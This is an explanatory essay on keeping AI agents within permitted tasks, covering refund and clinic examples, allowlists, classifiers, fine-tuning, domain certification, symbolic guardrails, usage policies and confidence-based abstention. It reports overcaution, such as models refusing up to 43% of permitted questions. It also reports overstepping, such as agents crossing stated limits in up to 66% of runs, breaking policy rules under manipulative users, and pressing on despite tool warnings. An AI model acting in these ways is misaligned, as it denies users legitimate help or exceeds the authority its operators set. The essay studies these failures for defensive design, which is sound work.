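The lower limit for unsupported claims works like the lower speed limit in rain. The shop could also add a reduced mode for when the payment records are unavailable, in which the agent answers questions about deliveries but makes no payments.

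The nearest equivalent of a minimal risk condition is a state in which no money is moving, the customer knows what will happen next, and a member of staff has the case. The agent has to check every condition before it pays, because Hsu and colleagues class moving funds as irreversible. Stopping can cause problems here, as it can on a road. If the agent passes a case to staff and nobody reads the queue over a holiday weekend, the customer has no refund and nobody to ask about it.

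Three awkward requests test the wording. In one, a customer whose $180 coffee machine arrived broken asks for two refunds of $90. The $100 limit applies to the whole order, so the agent passes the case to staff. Had the shop written "$100 per refund", the agent could have paid both. The unit of a limit matters because customers may split a claim to stay under it.

Another customer wants $35 back for a jumper because its blue doesn't match the photograph. His language, the amount and the records are all within the limits, but the shop has not said whether this counts as "not the item ordered" or a change of mind, and two members of staff might well disagree. The shop could rule that an item is wrong only if the product code on its label differs from the code in the order. Here the codes match, so the jumper would fall outside the domain and a person would deal with it. This rule is easy to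 apply, but it sends staff some simple complaints that the agent could have settled.

The last customer asks for a $40 refund on a kettle that arrived with a broken lid, and mentions that her son's hand is still red. The request is within every limit that software could check. But she is also reporting an injury, which is an exit condition, and the agent will notice this only if it understands her remark. If it doesn't, she gets her refund and the shop keeps selling a kettle that may be dangerous.

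### Can a topic have a boundary?

The kettle example illustrates the main objection to borrowing ODDs from driving. A gauge can measure rain in millimetres an hour without relying on the software that drives the car, but no such instrument can detect whether a message is about an injury. The agent has to interpret the message to find out whether it may handle it, so the same model whose errors made an ODD necessary also judges whether the ODD applies. Customers can also adapt their wording, for example by leaving out threats of legal action once they learn that these lead to a slower answer.

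One of the worked profiles from Hsu and colleagues, for an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime, has the same difficulty. Its domain covers rapid movement of funds and structuring (splitting up transactions to avoid attention), but not terrorist financing or sanctions evasion. However, a burst of transfers may turn out to be sanctions evasion, and the agent may discover this only after doing most of the work. The profile requires the agent to pass a test of boundary detection, which is useful only if the testers can agree on which alerts fall outside the domain.

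The contrast with rain is somewhat overstated. Published ODDs are vague about rain even though anyone can measure it. The product code gives the shop a precise condition where it had a vague one, but a shop cannot replace every judgment about meaning with a code.

One reply is to limit the tools, data and users rather than the topic. Hsu and colleagues describe an agent that works on failed payments at a bank. It may read records, analyse them, write drafts and add internal notes, but it may not move funds or contact anyone outside the bank, whatever the subject. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly hold that a medical advice system should be unable to query its underlying language model about how to make chemical weapons. For the refund agent, a payment tool that rejects anything above $100 per order enforces that limit regardless of what is said in the conversation. If the agent wrongly refunds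 50 orders in a month, the shop loses at most $5,000.

Tool limits do much less to prevent harm that needs no special tool. The refund agent must be able to reply to customers, so it could tell the kettle's owner that the kettle is safe to use. The shop could restrict it to replies staff have written in advance, but the agent could still overlook the injury. Limits on single agents can also fail when several agents work together. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Together they can do something that none could do alone, so the bank has to write limits for the whole group.

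The other reply is to make domains very small. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest "micro-ODDs" for the backup systems that step in when a self-driving car's main software goes wrong. In dense traffic, the backup could be a forward-looking radar that triggers the brakes. On a highway, it could be a camera that looks further ahead and slows the car. Each backup has an easier job than a single one for all roads, so it should raise fewer false alarms and intervene less crudely. A detector has to work out which micro-ODD the car is in, and engineers must be able to trust it. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is simple enough that a trustworthy one is conceivable, perhaps without any AI.

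The shop could similarly define a small domain as the cases where the customer has pressed a button marked "my parcel never arrived", the order cost less than $100, and the courier has not scanned the parcel for 14 days. Software can check all three conditions without interpreting any text.

Covering most of the shop's requests this way would take many small domains, and some requests would be sorted into the wrong one. Suppose the agent is right on 99% of the requests that reach the correct domain, but the shop's software sends 30 out of 1,000 to the wrong one. The agent would handle those 30 under the wrong rules, while making only about 10 errors on the other 970. Buttons would make the sorting more reliable, but they would give the kettle's owner no obvious place to mention her son's hand.

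Very small domains also weaken the case for using a language model at all. An ordinary program could refund the customer whose parcel never arrived, because that request needs no interpretation. A language model helps the shop most with requests like those about the jumper and the kettle, where customers describe a problem in their own words, but boundaries are hardest to write down for these requests.

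## How can a system be kept to a list of permitted tasks?

A clinic or shop that has listed what its model may do also needs a way to enforce the list. Methods range from a sentence in the model's instructions to software that makes forbidden actions impossible. How well each method works depends partly on the kind of list it enforces.

### Allowlists and blocklists

A blocklist, the opposite of an allowlist, permits everything it does not name. The two differ most when a request is new. Suppose a drug comes onto the market after the clinic has written its list. If the list is a blocklist of risky drugs, the model may renew the new drug. If it is an allowlist, a pharmacist handles the request until somebody has assessed the drug and added it. The writer of a blocklist has to foresee everything that could go wrong. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail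 Development Methodology*, consider it infeasible to list every off-topic or unsafe request by hand.

An allowlist blocks some work that the model would have done correctly. Suppose that 20 of the clinic's 1,000 weekly renewal requests concern something nobody thought of when writing the list, and that the model would get 15 of them right. A blocklist would let all 20 through, including the five wrong renewals. If the drugs are as dangerous as opioids and the pharmacy catches only one of the five, the harm is about $200,000. Under an allowlist, a pharmacist would review all 20 at $10 each, for a total of $200, and 15 of those reviews would be unnecessary. A blocklist is better for appointment letters, because five errors would do only about $50 of harm, less than the cost of reviewing 20 letters.

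Mistakes in an allowlist are also easier to notice. A patient whose request the model wrongly refuses will probably complain, but a wrong renewal may go unnoticed until it does harm. Refusals can still leave people stuck. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes an assistant for questions about university policy, notes that strict filters often refuse valid questions because they contain an out-of-scope term. When the assistant refuses a question, it searches its documents for related material and suggests a wording it can accept. Its designers have not yet measured how well this works.

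An allowlist is less restrictive when its entries are broad. If the clinic permits "heart medicines", a new heart medicine is permitted as soon as it goes on sale. Similarly, "rainfall" in a car's operating conditions includes downpours. The clinic can avoid this problem by naming individual drugs.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to enforce a list is to put it in the system prompt, the developer's text that the model receives before the user's messages. Two error rates measure how well this works. The leakage rate is the share of out-of-scope requests that the model answers, and the false-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that it refuses.

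*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, refused permitted questions and answered off-topic ones. Each system prompt set out the assistant's role, what it could and could not do, and examples of good refusals. Each assistant received 50 questions within its purpose and 3,351 off-topic questions from a general-knowledge exam. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the assistants refused about 1% of the permitted questions and answered 1.6% of the off-topic ones. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, they refused almost no permitted questions and answered 5% of the off-topic ones. With Anthropic's smaller and older Claude 3.5 Haiku, they answered 92% of the off-topic questions, given the same prompts.

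Refusal rates also varied by language. Gemma-3 27B, one of Google's open models, refused 94% of the off-topic questions in English but only 50% of the Chinese versions. An online shop that serves customers in English and Spanish should therefore test its agent's refusals in both languages.

Firmer instructions can help, but their effect is hard to predict. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the system prompt after each question, Meta's Llama-3.3 70B refused 98% of off-topic questions, up from 70%, and its false refusals rose by only about one percentage point. With the same reminder, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43% of permitted questions, up from 3%.

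These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. The test was also easy in one respect, because an exam question is clearly outside a bank assistant's job. Requests near the boundary are harder to recognise, and so are those from people trying to get past the instructions. GPT-5's refusal rate fell to 63% against such people. A model may also overstep its limits to finish a task. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on eight models tasks that they could complete only by crossing a limit stated in words, and estimates that they crossed it in 13% to 66% of runs.

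### A classifier that screens requests

A developer can instead put a separate program, called a classifier, in front of the model. Chua and colleagues built one for Singapore's Government Technology Agency. It reads the system prompt and the user's request together and estimates the probability that the request is off-topic. The developer chooses the probability above which the system refuses. The classifier is small, so it takes only about 0.03 seconds per request.

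A new product has no real requests on which to train a classifier, so Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of system prompts and requests, about half of them off-topic. On 17,201 pairs held back for testing, their better classifier caught 99% of the off-topic requests, and 99% of the requests it flagged were off-topic. Since the test was evenly split between on-topic and off-topic requests, this implies leakage and false-refusal rates of about 1% each. GPT-4o, given only an instruction to refuse off-topic requests, let through 3% of them and refused about 6% of the legitimate ones.

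Real traffic is seldom split evenly between permitted and off-topic requests. If 100 of 10,000 requests are off-topic, a classifier that misjudges 1% of each kind will refuse 99 of the off-topic requests and 99 of the 9,900 permitted ones, so half of its refusals will be mistakes.

The classifier also did worse on requests from other sources. Chua and colleagues paired three outside collections of harmful prompts with their narrow system prompts, so that nearly every request was out of scope. The classifier that scored 99% on the first test caught 74% to 83% of these requests. A second design, which had caught 95% on the first test, caught 86% to 99%. The first test used questions from the same model as the training data, and it was evidently a poor guide to which classifier would do better on requests from other sources.

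### Training a model to refuse

Training can build the limits into the model itself. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one experiment, they permitted language tasks such as summarising news and judging whether a film review was positive, and trained the model to refuse mathematics and programming. They then tested it on those forbidden tasks and on other kinds of forbidden request not included in its training.

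Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer permitted requests correctly and to reply "I cannot answer that" to forbidden ones. The circuit-breaker method trains the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes a request, to stay stable for permitted requests and move far from their original values for forbidden ones, so that the model can no longer produce a sensible answer to those. A probe is a small classifier trained to accept or reject requests based on these numbers, without changing the model.

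| Method | Permitted requests refused | Forbidden requests answered, kinds seen in training | Forbidden requests answered, kinds not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 10% | 30% | 58% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 5% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| Probe | 19% | 0% | 9% |

Fine-tuning worked very well on the kinds of request it had covered and poorly on the rest. The developers had meant to teach an allowlist, but the model learned something closer to a blocklist of mathematics and programming. Similarly, a clinic that fine-tuned a model to refuse opioid and sedative renewals could find that it still renewed chemotherapy drugs. When Yunis and colleagues reversed the lists, permitting mathematics and programming and forbidding language tasks, fine-tuning again leaked much more on unseen kinds (48%) than on seen ones (1%). In that experiment, circuit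 breakers leaked only 4% on unseen kinds, and the probe leaked 7%.

More varied examples of what to refuse narrowed this gap, and with enough of them fine-tuning became the best method overall. Circuit breakers did better when there were few kinds of examples, but they were hard to tune, and small changes in training length could greatly change the results. In the first experiment, fine-tuning also nearly doubled the model's score on the permitted tasks. Each of these results comes from a small model that was already old in 2024, so they are better evidence of how the methods differ than of the leakage rate a developer should expect today.

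### A bound on off-topic output

All of these leakage rates are measurements on a sample of requests, and a user may always send one that the sample did not resemble. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a mathematical bound that holds for every possible prompt. Their system pairs a large general model, L, with a small guide model, G, which has learned only from text in the permitted domain. L writes an answer y to the prompt x, and the system releases the answer only if

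L(y|x) / G(y) ≤ 2^(kN)

Here L(y|x) is the probability that L assigns to the answer y given the prompt x, G(y) is the guide's probability for the same answer, N is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and k is a threshold that the developer sets. If the answer fails the test, L generates another. After T failed attempts, the system abstains.

For example, suppose L gives each token of its answer a probability of 0.1. A medical guide might give each token 0.05 if the answer is about medicine, so L's probability is twice the guide's, but only 0.01 if the answer is about geography, a ratio of ten. With k = 2, the limit is a ratio of four per token, so the system releases the medical answer and rejects the geography answer.

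The bound follows from the test. The system can release y only if L(y|x) is no greater than 2^(kN) × G(y), and it has at most T chances to do so. Therefore

probability of releasing y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The guide never reads the prompt, so changing the prompt cannot raise the bound. If the geography answer is 20 tokens long and the system gets one try, the bound is (4 × 0.01)^20, or about 1 in 10^28. Another prompt might make L almost certain to write that answer, but the system would then reject it.

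Emde and colleagues call a system certified at a level ε if the bound is at most ε for every answer in a forbidden set. They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a guide trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, and a forbidden set of answers on other subjects. At the threshold that best separated the two kinds of answer, the system rejected 99% of the off-topic answers and 1% of the medical ones. A strong guarantee required a stricter threshold, and at ε = 1 in 100,000 the system rejected 15% of the medical answers.

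The restriction also lowered the score on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research. The unrestricted model answered 73.4% of the questions correctly. The restricted system would release correct answers to 66.7% of them at ε = 1 in 100,000 and 47.7% at 1 in 10 billion. A busy service may need an ε in this range. Emde and colleagues give the example of a system that receives ten requests a second and whose owner can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, which requires an ε of about one in a billion.

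The guarantee is narrow. It limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, and there are far too many possible off-topic answers to add these limits up. The certificate also covers only the forbidden answers in the test set. Because the guide is not given the question, it may accept an answer that fits the domain only by coincidence. For example, a tax assistant could correctly reply "Once a year" to a question about tax returns, and the system might release the same reply to someone who asked how often to shower.

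It matters more for a clinic that the guide often fails to distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. It can therefore keep a model on the subject of medicine without detecting a tenfold error in a dose. A guide trained on general medical text would also do little to separate blood-pressure renewals from opioid renewals.

### Fewer tools and fixed rules

A developer can also limit an agent's tools by leaving some out altogether or by having ordinary code check each use before it takes effect. The shop, for example, could use a payment tool that rejects refunds above $100. The clinic's renewal software could check the drug's code against the allowlist and reject any drug not on it, so the model could not renew oxycodone even if it misread a patient's message.

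In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails and study their limits. They first examined 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents. 61% gave the agent no safety rules and expected it to follow common sense. Another 24% stated only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven benchmarks, or 9%, had rules precise enough to check against the agent's actions. Five of those seven had rules that applied to all of an agent's tasks, and all five were for agents with a narrow job.

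Next, Hong and colleagues checked which rules in three agents' written policies code could enforce. One agent handled airline bookings, one was a voice assistant in a car, and one worked with electronic medical records. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they had AI models write one. Code could enforce 42 of the 51 airline rules, 17 of the 18 car rules and 34 of the 57 medical rules, for a total of 93 out of 126, or 74%.

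Nearly all of the 93 rules needed only simple measures. The most common was to check a tool's inputs, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Other measures made the software itself ask the user for confirmation, or replaced the model's wording with a fixed message. Five rules, all medical, needed more complex measures, such as tracking where information came from or blocking every other tool until the user had logged in.

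The remaining 33 rules concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or judgments of meaning. For example, the airline's agent was not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, but code cannot reliably detect whether a customer has asked. A company could instead use a cruder rule that allows compensation only when the customer types the word "compensation". Like the shop's rule about product codes, this would be easy to enforce but would fail some customers with a fair claim.

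Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without the checks on 50 airline tasks, 100 car tasks and 300 medical tasks. The system prompt contained the full policy both times. They also wrote 50 medical tasks in which the user tried to make the agent break a rule.

| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
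|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical, with a manipulative user | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks in place, no violations occurred because the code rejected every action that would have broken one of these rules. The agents also completed more tasks. The gains on the car and medical tasks were statistically significant, but those on the airline tasks could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that when an action fails, the agent learns from the error message what was wrong and tries something else instead of finishing with a wrong result. The study did not count false refusals separately, but completion rates should have fallen if the checks had often blocked legitimate actions.

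The medical agent's results also give a rough measure of the effect of narrower tools alone. The original version had two general tools that could send almost any request to the records system, and it broke a rule in 39% of runs. Replacing them with eight tools for specific jobs reduced this to 23%, but task completion also fell from 64% to 59%. Adding the checks raised task completion to 67%.

The zero violation rate applies only to the rules that the code enforced. On the medical tasks, the code enforced 23 of the 57 rules, partly because some of the others needed a doctor to supply facts such as the proper dosage units for each drug. Three benchmarks are also a small sample, and a policy written by an AI model may differ from one a hospital would write. Still, the results strongly support enforcing in code whatever code can check. Switching the airline agent from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the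 share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%, but a few lines of code could have enforced the rules that were still broken. For rules that depend on meaning, such as noticing that a customer has mentioned an injury, a developer still has to rely on instructions, training and classifiers.

### Limits in law and contract

Someone also has to be responsible for setting the limits. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, proposes giving every agent a written job description that covers its mission, authority, working environment and standards of performance. Park argues that without one, nobody can tell after an accident whether the model reasoned badly or its manager failed to set clear permissions. Park supports the proposal with two worked cases and no measurements, but laws and contracts already assign responsibility in a similar way.

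In the United States, the "intended use" of a medical device is the purpose its maker intends, judged by evidence such as its labels, advertising and design. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves most higher-risk devices for a particular use, and a maker that wants to sell one for a substantially different use generally has to apply again. This works as an allowlist for the maker, but federal law lets doctors use a legally marketed device on their own patients for other purposes (off-label use), because the FDA regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine to others. If the FDA has cleared a program to find strokes in adults' brain scans, a doctor may try it on a child's scan, even if the maker has never shown that it works on children.

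The EU's AI Act relies on a similar idea, the "intended purpose", which is the use that a system's provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. The intended purpose largely determines whether a system counts as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider foreseeable misuse, and organisations that deploy these systems must follow the instructions. An organisation that repurposes any other system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties. This rule covers some of what America would call off-label use, but the Act does not count people as deployers when they use AI privately. Someone who asks a general chatbot about her own chest pain has no instructions to follow, and the chatbot's provider may never have specified a medical purpose.

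Regulators sometimes write narrower lists for a single product, such as the drugs an AI system may renew in Utah or the claims the English law firm Garfield.Law may handle with AI. AI companies' own rules mostly list prohibited uses instead, and set extra conditions for other uses that are risky.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets such conditions for recommendations in areas that include law, medicine, finance, credit and insurance. A qualified person must review each recommendation, with the power to change it, before anyone relies or acts on it. The person it affects must be told that AI produced it. When a model controls equipment that could hurt someone, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment. The policy also contractually requires a controller independent of the model to enforce fixed rules for the equipment, such as limits on speed or dose.

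The policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. An earlier version, explained in Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, applied the high-risk conditions only to output that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current version applies them to anyone who uses Anthropic's models to make a high-risk recommendation, and its medical category includes recommending or adjusting a medication. A clinic whose renewal system uses one of these models would therefore probably need a qualified person to review even the blood-pressure renewals, however low the model's error rate.

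OpenAI's *Usage Policies* forbid using its products for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule dates from October 2025 and did not change what the models do. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note to clients from the law firm Baker Donelson, points out that people can still ask for legal and medical advice, and the legal website FindLaw also expected the models to keep providing it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for AI companies to shift liability to their users.

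A contract can settle who is to blame for an off-label use without preventing it. Anthropic monitors for breaches, can suspend accounts, and blocks some outputs as the model produces them. But a company that sees only the conversation may be unable to tell whether a pharmacist read the model's recommendation before the patient did.

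## How well can a model tell which of its answers are wrong?

Even when a clinic limits a model to an allowlist of task classes, the model will get some permitted requests wrong. To pass those to a pharmacist, the clinic needs a confidence score that tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The better the score separates the two, the fewer right answers the clinic sends to the pharmacist for each wrong one it catches.

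### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers have worked on predictors that can decline to answer since the 1950s. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, use the standard definition, which splits the system into two functions. The predictor f gives an answer f(x) to each case x. The selector g decides whether to release that answer, by comparing a confidence score s with a threshold τ:

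g(x) = 1 (release) if s(x, f(x)) ≥ τ, and g(x) = 0 (abstain) otherwise

Let L(x) be 1 if the answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Over n cases,

coverage = Σ g(x) / n

selective risk = Σ L(x) g(x) / Σ g(x)

Suppose a model answers 100 renewal requests and the clinic sorts the answers from most to least confident. The 50 most confident contain 1 error, the next 30 contain 3, and the last 20 contain 8.

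| Answers released | Coverage | Errors released | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 most confident | 50% | 1 | 2% |
| The 80 most confident | 80% | 4 | 5% |
| All 100 | 100% | 12 | 12% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. A perfect score would rank the 88 right answers first, so selective risk would stay at zero up to 88% coverage and then rise to 12% at full coverage. If the score were unrelated to correctness, selective risk would stay near 12% throughout, and abstaining would give the pharmacist more work without lowering the error rate of the remaining answers.

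Two numbers often summarize the curve. One is the area under it, which is smaller for a better score. The other is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the AUROC is about 0.82 if the answers within each of the three groups have equal scores.

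### Five kinds of confidence score

The score that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigns to its answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.65. Long answers get low products, so some developers use the average per token instead (the geometric mean, here 0.87). Companies often hide these probabilities. The experiments in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) could use them only for an open model, because they were not available for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score also depends on wording, so a model that is sure of a dose but splits its probability between "50 mg" and "fifty milligrams" will get a low score for either answer.

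Semantic entropy avoids this problem. The developer asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0. If eight say 50 mg and two say 100 mg, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Low entropy counts as high confidence. A simpler version, self-consistency, takes the share of samples that agree with the chosen answer. Both cost as many runs of the model as there are samples.

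A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. This stated confidence is available from any model that can follow the instruction.

In self-verification, the developer shows the model its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" as its next word, divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

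The last method is a probe, a small classifier that the developer trains to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. This requires access to those activations and a set of questions with known answers. Because the probe is trained on answers labeled right or wrong, it has information about the model's mistakes that the other four scores lack.

### Ranking and calibration

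Selective prediction depends only on how a confidence score ranks the answers. Calibration depends on whether the score's values match how often the answers are right, and a score can meet either standard without meeting the other.

Suppose the clinic's software attaches "88% confident" to all 100 answers, and 88 of them are right. The software is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to send one request to the pharmacist instead of another. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to criticise expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration. This measure sorts answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy produces an error of zero, and so does giving 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong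 one.

Subramani and colleagues also describe the reverse case, a score that is 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one. Its ranking is perfect, but its calibration error is 0.25. A clinic that released every answer scoring above 0.5 would release all the right answers and no wrong ones. If it assumed the scores were calibrated and released only answers scoring at least 0.9, it would release nothing. Calibration therefore matters to anyone who picks a threshold by treating the score as the probability that an answer is right.

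Correcting a model's overconfidence may not make its confidence scores any better at identifying wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placements that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative task. The model's token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but only 53% of the placements were correct. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It lowered average confidence to 53% and calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16. The corrected probabilities were no better at separating wrong placements from correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.64 before, a difference that could be due to chance.

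Subramani and colleagues propose a measure that rewards both properties, averaged over low-risk and high-risk uses. A confidence score gets 1 if it always leads the user to trust right answers and reject wrong ones, and 0 if it always does the opposite. On a test of whether models call software tools correctly, the raw token probabilities of six models averaged 0.53. Recalibrating them raised this to 0.78, and probes reached 0.87. Someone choosing by calibration error alone would have picked the recalibrated probabilities over the more useful probes, because the probes had a larger error (up to 0.07, compared with 0.02).

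### How well the scores rank answers

No single method is best in every case. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a probe on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, entropy ranked answers better for Llama 3.2 3B (AUROC 0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral 8B (0.82 against 0.75). The probe was better for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84), and the two tied at 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B.

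The two scores were only moderately correlated, which suggests that they detect partly different errors. Phillips and colleagues therefore combined them with a logistic regression, and the combination generally beat entropy alone on the trivia and on two sets of medical questions. The main exception was on the harder medical set, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system keep to a target error rate. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model gets many answers wrong.

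How well a model can tell which of its answers are wrong depends as much on the kind of question as on the model. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, evaluated self-verification on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge has difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite a common misconception. The table shows the results for Qwen-7B, the model that gained most from self-verification.

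| Test | Confidence score | AUROC | Errors at 80% coverage | Errors at 50% coverage | Largest coverage with at most 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average token probability | 0.56 | 37% | 36% | 1% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.89 | 27% | 12% | 46% |
| ARC-Challenge | Whole-answer probability | 0.75 | 24% | 15% | 33% |
| TruthfulQA | Average token probability | 0.59 | 44% | 39% | under 1% |
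| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.67 | 40% | 35% | under 1% |
| TruthfulQA | Whole-answer probability | 0.74 | 38% | 26% | 12% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification turned a nearly useless score into a good one. On TruthfulQA it helped only a little, and the probability of the whole answer did better and didn't require a second run of the model. That comparison is not quite fair because Phalod used whole-answer probability to choose the answers as well as to rank them, so the lower error rates may partly reflect better answers rather than better ranking.

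Smaller models sometimes did worse than chance. When TinyLlama-1.1B checked its own TruthfulQA answers, the AUROC was 0.36, so it was more likely to endorse a wrong answer than a right one. For Qwen-1.5B, rewording the question raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62. Phalod tentatively suggests that a model can notice a slip in its reasoning on a second look but will repeat a misconception it has learned. The two tests differ in other ways, so the experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

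All of these models are small, and larger ones are better at stating their confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten samples. On one set of tests, stated confidence ranked answers better for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.85 against 0.75), Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.81 against 0.73) and the largest Qwen3.5 model (0.81 against 0.79), with a fraction of the computation. Sampling was still slightly better for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. On two other sets, stated confidence scored only 0.62 to 0.75 across the four models, so a clinic would have to measure how well it works on the clinic's own requests.

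Calibration has improved too, but unevenly. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time with a calibration error of 0.07, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 83% of the time with an error of 0.09. The cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time with an error of 0.34. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models. High-performing models can also be poorly calibrated. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second-best performer, but its calibration error of 0.27 was more than twice GPT-5.2's.

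### Questions that have no answer

A model may need to abstain for either of two reasons. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) separates questions that nobody could answer as asked from questions that have an answer but that this model will get wrong. A prescription renewal request that omits the dose is an example of the first kind, and a clear request about a drug the model knows little about is an example of the second. The scores above mostly target the second kind, but a model that cannot recognise the first will also invent answers.

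*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the first kind with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions. Some questions lacked a key detail, such as a dog's weight when the owner asks how much of a drug to give it and the vet prescribed the drug per kilogram. Others rested on a false premise, had no known answer, depended on opinion, or concerned events after the model's training. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and it agreed with human judgments 88% of the time.

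Among the 20 models, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Meta's Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at it. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention dropped even in mathematics. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level or fell. In their written reasoning, the models often noted that something was missing, but then assumed a value and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

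Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training on problems with checkable answers teaches models to always give an answer. A system prompt that listed situations where models should abstain helped noticeably, without causing many needless refusals.

Later work supports the suspicion about training. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, again found that reasoning models abstained less well than their ordinary counterparts, and less well than 83 people who answered a sample of the same questions. The models usually noted the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with the reward

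reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the first sentence that notes missing information. The last term penalises reasoning that continues after that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three percentage points. A plain reward for right answers and proper abstentions also improved abstention. This is some of the direct evidence that Kalai and colleagues lacked when they blamed guessing on how developers score models.

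Agents built on stronger models still have trouble recognizing when they shouldn't go ahead with a task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should do the task, and in the other something is missing, contradictory or broken, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded on 81% of the tasks they should have done but only 59% of those they should have declined.

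A model that completed the first version of a pair was no more likely to stop on the second, and if anything slightly less likely. Some warnings appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had received the warning from one of its tools and continued anyway. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Average scores were highest for warnings about missing tools (67%) and lowest for conflicting evidence (28%).

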